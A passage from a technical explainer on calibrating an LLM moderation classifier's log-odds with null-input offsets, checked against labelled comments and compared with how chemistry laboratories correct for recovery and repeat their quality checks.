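Labels can also show what the offset should have been. If the model's probabilities are right, they should add up to about the number of violations in the sample. The team sums the probabilities under each of four treatments and compares the totals with the 10 violations that people found.

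| Treatment | Added to each log-odds | Violations predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the score alone | 0 | 11.1 ± 2.2 |
| Subtract half the reading | +0.7 | 14.9 ± 2.5 |
| Subtract the full reading | +1.4 | 19.7 ± 2.8 |
| Subtract the full reading, then add the 10% base rate | −0.8 | 7.8 ± 1.9 |

The ± figure is the standard deviation the count would have if the probabilities were right, calculated as the square root of the sum of p(1 − p) over the comments. Full subtraction predicts 9.7 too many violations, or 3.5 standard deviations. This is much stronger evidence against full subtraction than the drop in accuracy, because this test uses all 100 scores and the accuracy comparison uses only the 12 labels that changed.

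The team can also solve for the constant that makes the prediction equal 10. That constant is about −0.2, with a standard error of about 0.5, whereas full subtraction adds 1.4. Labelling 400 comments would halve the standard error.

The sample doesn't show whether it is better to leave the score alone or to subtract the reading and add the base rate, but each comment gets the same label either way. Subtracting half the reading also leaves the labels unchanged, though its prediction is 2 standard deviations too high. The team therefore leaves the score alone and reports the offset. On a platform with the same scores, full subtraction would have fitted best if the sample had contained 20 violations, and half subtraction if it had contained 15.

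The full subtraction found 3 more violations but also raised 9 more false alarms. As with the help desk, the team may still want a lower threshold if missing a violation is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, but it should choose that threshold using the labelled comments and how bad each kind of error is.

### What to report and when to repeat the tests

Thompson and colleagues recommend that laboratories correct for recovery by default. AOAC International, an association that sets standards for chemical analysis, endorsed the scientific principles but not correction as a general policy. A version of the recommendation published by the UN's food agency, the FAO, leaves out the advice to correct but keeps the requirement that every result state whether the laboratory corrected it and, if so, by how much and how it derived the correction.

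The team's report could read: "We applied no correction. Three null inputs gave log-odds of −1.8, −1.4 and −1.0 for 'violation'. Subtracting their average would have changed 12 of 100 labels, 9 of them wrongly."

All five results apply only to the prompt, model and data tested, and Bhatt and Ivanova found that corrections rarely transfer when any of these changes. Updating a model can change the offset substantially. When the input was a single space, Liu and colleagues measured log-odds of "safe" of 1.1 for the first Llama-Guard, 4.5 for the second and 2.3 for the third. A user who kept the first model's offset after upgrading to the second would have undercorrected the log-odds by 3.4.

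Laboratories also repeat their checks when nothing has obviously changed. The EPA requires laboratories to run a blank and a known standard after every ten samples and at the end of each run. If the calibration fails, the laboratory must reanalyse every sample since the last standard that passed. Thompson and colleagues advise plotting routine recovery results on a chart with limits. While the results stay within the limits, the laboratory keeps its original recovery estimate, which is usually more accurate because it is based on more measurements.

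A language-model user can do the same by running the first three tests automatically, on a schedule and after every change of prompt or model. If only the prompt or model has changed, the user can rescore the same labelled comments. If the comments have changed, for example because the platform has opened in a new country, the last two tests need new labels.
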